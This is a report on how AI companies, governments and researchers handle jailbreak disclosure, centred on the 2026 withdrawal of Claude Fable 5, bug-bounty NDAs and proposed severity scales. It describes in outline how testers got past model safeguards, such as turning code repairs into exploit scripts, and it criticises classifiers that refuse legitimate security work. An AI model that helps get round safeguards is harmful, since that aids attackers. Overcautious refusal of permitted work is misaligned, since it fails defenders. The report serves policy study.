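The case for secrecy is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. Once a working method and the dangerous answers are public, no company can withdraw them, and the same method may work on models whose makers have not heard of it. An NDA gives a company a legal remedy if a tester publishes before the company has a fix. Anthropic also said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it made the bounty invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. When that bounty ended in May 2025, the company replaced it with another invite-only program, at first for Claude Opus 4.

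Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that testers should keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but object to how much else the agreements cover and for how long. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither company's terms clearly allow a tester to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious defect because jailbreaks often transfer between models.

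Anthropic sets much shorter limits when it reports flaws in other software. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it announced that from January 2027 it would generally give software makers 30 days before publishing a serious vulnerability and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. It reasoned that AI now helps people write fixes faster and makes it more likely that someone else will find the same bug. The second point also applies to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. If outsiders can find jailbreaks that easily, silencing one tester offers limited protection. The comparison with software is imperfect, though, because a software maker can usually fix a vulnerability permanently with a patch.

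Companies also decide how serious a jailbreak is, often using criteria that testers cannot see. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to rate jailbreaks as less serious. In June 2026 Anthropic examined a publicly posted claim that someone had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. It also said it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was assessing its own product, and outsiders had no access to the usage records.

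Some testers stay away because of these terms. After OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, several users of the forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants and leave them no recourse if the company rejected a submission. One wrote that the work suited their interests but that the NDA was "a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many capable people declined to take part. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has acknowledged a related danger, that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate and well-paid way to report it.

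### Anthropic's open channel and the proposed clearinghouse

Anthropic has adopted much more open rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone may submit one without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with the company, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government intervened over the model's cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks so differently. The timing supports their inference. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model helps someone attack, but cannot protect people against a new pathogen in the same way. That could justify hiding the details of a biological jailbreak for much longer, but not forbidding a tester ever to mention that it had existed.

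Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other affected developers.
- Companies should publish their grading criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and defenses with one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement for this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

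Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the process. It would check submitters' identities, grade each report against a common standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and would pay the finder a bounty with the companies' money. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

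CERT/CC already does part of the clearinghouse's work, and its 2025 notice shows the plan's main weakness, that companies can ignore the coordinator. Publishing repair times would put some pressure on them. The clearinghouse would also hold a large stock of working jailbreaks, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from any one company. It would depend on money from the companies it graded, although a common standard would make favoritism easier to spot.

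### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

David Kuszmar reported Inception to CERT/CC in 2025. In a July 2026 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) described several weaknesses that worked on nearly all major language models and called for companies to slow deployment until researchers understood the problem better.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published by a Greek technology news site on December 5, takes up what happened next. Of seven jailbreaks described in July, two had worked on Claude. The researcher had reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing in November, he tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his emails. The account of the retest is his own, and it leaves open whether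 Anthropic never fixed the flaw or fixed it in one model and lost the fix in a later one.

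## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and what governments have done

In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, an AI model that was already on sale, and within hours nobody could use it. Anthropic had released it on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable was for the general public, so Anthropic relied on Fable's safeguards to stop users from accessing those skills.

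The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this extra caution the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the government, but how is not public. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about potential security risks.

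Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to Anthropic said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a message every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, 2026).

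The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and on June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these commitments as partly existing work and partly its own proposals, so it is unclear whether the government demanded any of them.

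### The legal authority

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the legal basis was "most likely" the 2018 statute under which the department controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

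The statute lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security described the method as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national instead of a few named buyers.

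The public accounts of the Amazon report concern software flaws, so if the department relied on this power, it would have needed to connect those flaws to weapons of mass destruction. Without seeing the letter, nobody outside the government can judge whether it did.

Others doubted the government's motive. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said the administration had weakened other export controls while making "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

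Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would affect outside testers too. A foreign researcher at an American university could lose access to a model halfway through a study, and a company's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts could not override a government order.

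### How serious the bypass was

A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Officials said the company had dismissed their concerns, and that they had warned it beforehand that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. They also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

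Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. It gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

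Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic showed it to her. She said the researchers had asked for help that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). By her account, Fable refused to review faulty code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then worked by hand to turn the repairs into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris argued that no company could remove this ability without making its model worse at fixing bugs.

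This is good evidence that the examples in the report were not dangerous, although it comes from Anthropic and from an expert Anthropic approached, Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. It is weaker evidence about the officials' larger claim. Weak models can find simple flaws, so a test on simple flaws cannot show how much more Fable would have done with harder ones. The government has published nothing to support its claim about the full abilities of Mythos, and the dispute is unresolved.

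A jailbreak alone cannot explain the order. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after six hours. The model stayed on sale. The institute had also jailbroken Fable, and Anthropic disclosed this in the documentation it published with the model. The Amazon report probably drew a different response because of some combination of Fable's greater abilities, the standing of the people who reported the jailbreak and the government's poor relations with Anthropic.

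Anthropic acknowledged that its fix, a new classifier, would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This drawback fits Moussouris's argument, and in a later post she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### Consequences for people who report jailbreaks

After the Fable case, researchers also have to consider that a report may lead a government to withdraw the product for everyone, including the people they meant to help. Dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted. Moussouris wrote that defenders needed the model to find and fix bugs before attackers did.

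A finder who reports to a government therefore gives up control over the response. Under coordinated disclosure, the company normally fixes its product while people keep using it. In this case, a request to withdraw the model came within days of its release, before the two sides had agreed how serious the problem was.

Companies may become more guarded as a result. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that they might keep more models in-house and be less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. They would also have more reason to dispute a tester's findings or insist on confidentiality. But the threat of losing a product can make a company respond faster. Anthropic has since created a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened the cyber channel that requires no NDA.

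Amazon is a leading cloud provider, and officials acted on its findings within three days of the model's release. Few outsiders are likely to have that much influence. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply after sending xAI evidence about chemical weapons. When officials and companies respond according to the reporter's standing, they can exaggerate a minor problem and miss a serious one. This is the main argument for an agreed way of grading jailbreaks.

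### Anthropic's severity scale

Shortly after Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

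- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
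- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. But if the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but may not lower it.

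Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Breadth might have scored zero if the technique found only this flaw, but the assessor could still have raised the final level, because the rules allow this for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

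Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a current model to find Log4Shell. Every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring ends at CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale supports the position Anthropic had just taken against the government. The reasoning may still be right, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the score depends heavily on which examples a tester submits. A researcher who demonstrates a powerful technique on easy, well-known flaws, perhaps to avoid creating anything dangerous, might get a low score for a serious weakness.

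Measuring jailbreaks against other available tools has another drawback. When one company releases a model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less capability from jailbreaking everyone else's models. Every company's jailbreaks would then look less severe, even though attackers overall had become more capable.

Publishing a technique raises its score on the discoverability axis, so a company can cite its own rating scale as a reason to keep a tester quiet under an NDA.

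Anthropic's accompanying list of activities blocked by the same safeguards includes penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, all of which Anthropic classes as "high-risk dual use". The company recognizes that these are part of normal security work, but plans to block them in Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The list excludes jailbreaks that get Claude to reveal its system prompt. Anthropic does not count these as a cyber risk because it publishes the prompts itself.

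### Competing scales and who should apply them

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable was still unavailable. They overlap with Anthropic's, but the think tank wanted government agencies to make the assessment, namely the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
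|---|---|---|
| New abilities for an attacker | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and autonomous tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| Who makes the assessment | The developer | CAISI and the National Security Agency |

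The depth axis matters because models increasingly work for hours on their own. A jailbreak that produces one bad answer is less useful to an attacker than one that keeps working throughout a long task.

Under the CNAS plan, the agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and share the results across government. Depending on severity, the response would range from a patch to limiting access to users with verified identities to cutting off public access. This might well have prevented the confusion in June, because officials would have learned early whether weaker models could do the same things. But the agencies would also "authorize public disclosure", which would give the government a say over when a researcher may publish, and the plan does not protect the person who submits the jailbreak.

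The industry has continued to develop its own system for rating jailbreaks. On November 10, 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating them by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The proposed system is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

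Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) had already objected to leaving such a scale to the companies whose products it rates. The objection also applies to the Forum's framework, because the Forum is an industry body. Resilient Cyber preferred that an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, manage the scale. OWASP was already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

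The newsletter also warned against expecting too much from a score. CVSS ratings don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an affected system controls, and the US government no longer bases its own repair deadlines mainly on them. Likewise, a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot matters much less than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's servers.

### Legal protection for testers

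The Fable case expanded the US government's role in testing. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). An executive order of June 2 had also provided for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it. Government testing does not change the legal position of a researcher who tests a model uninvited.

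State laws offer little more. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

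In that kind of research, unlike in jailbreak testing, the researcher uses the AI to examine someone else's system with the owner's permission. The two overlap when a model refuses a legitimate security request and the researcher tries to get around the refusal. Disclose.io argues that the laws may make such refusals more common. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the measures give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission.

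The group calls this an inference, and the thresholds in the laws make it less likely. California's law and those modeled on it cover events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorized test would come close to that. Companies were also refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of the measures. The laws may therefore affect researchers, but probably much less than the companies' own caution does.

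Connecticut's wording is the most helpful because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not part of the risk that developers must plan for, though a developer can still block it. A Michigan bill, by contrast, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention permission.

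California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). When Disclose.io published its review in late August, a committee was reconciling two versions of a Massachusetts measure, and an older Illinois bill had not moved since April 2025.

The European Union has gone further than any of these states. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the results, provided the evaluators do not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public.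 The company's disclosure procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This combines the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024, with a much shorter embargo than their usual 90 days. It is also narrower, because companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators and the chapter deals with large-scale dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. An artist checking for copied film scenes would probably get no help from it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

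Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK, so a tester who checks whether an image generator will produce one risks prosecution if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorized developers and child protection organizations run these tests. Researchers without authorization would still risk prosecution.

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, also said the government was considering a defense under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main anti-hacking law, for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Jailbreak testers could rely on such a defense only if it counted flaws in a chatbot's safeguards as vulnerabilities. They face the same uncertainty under the US Justice Department's policy on security research.
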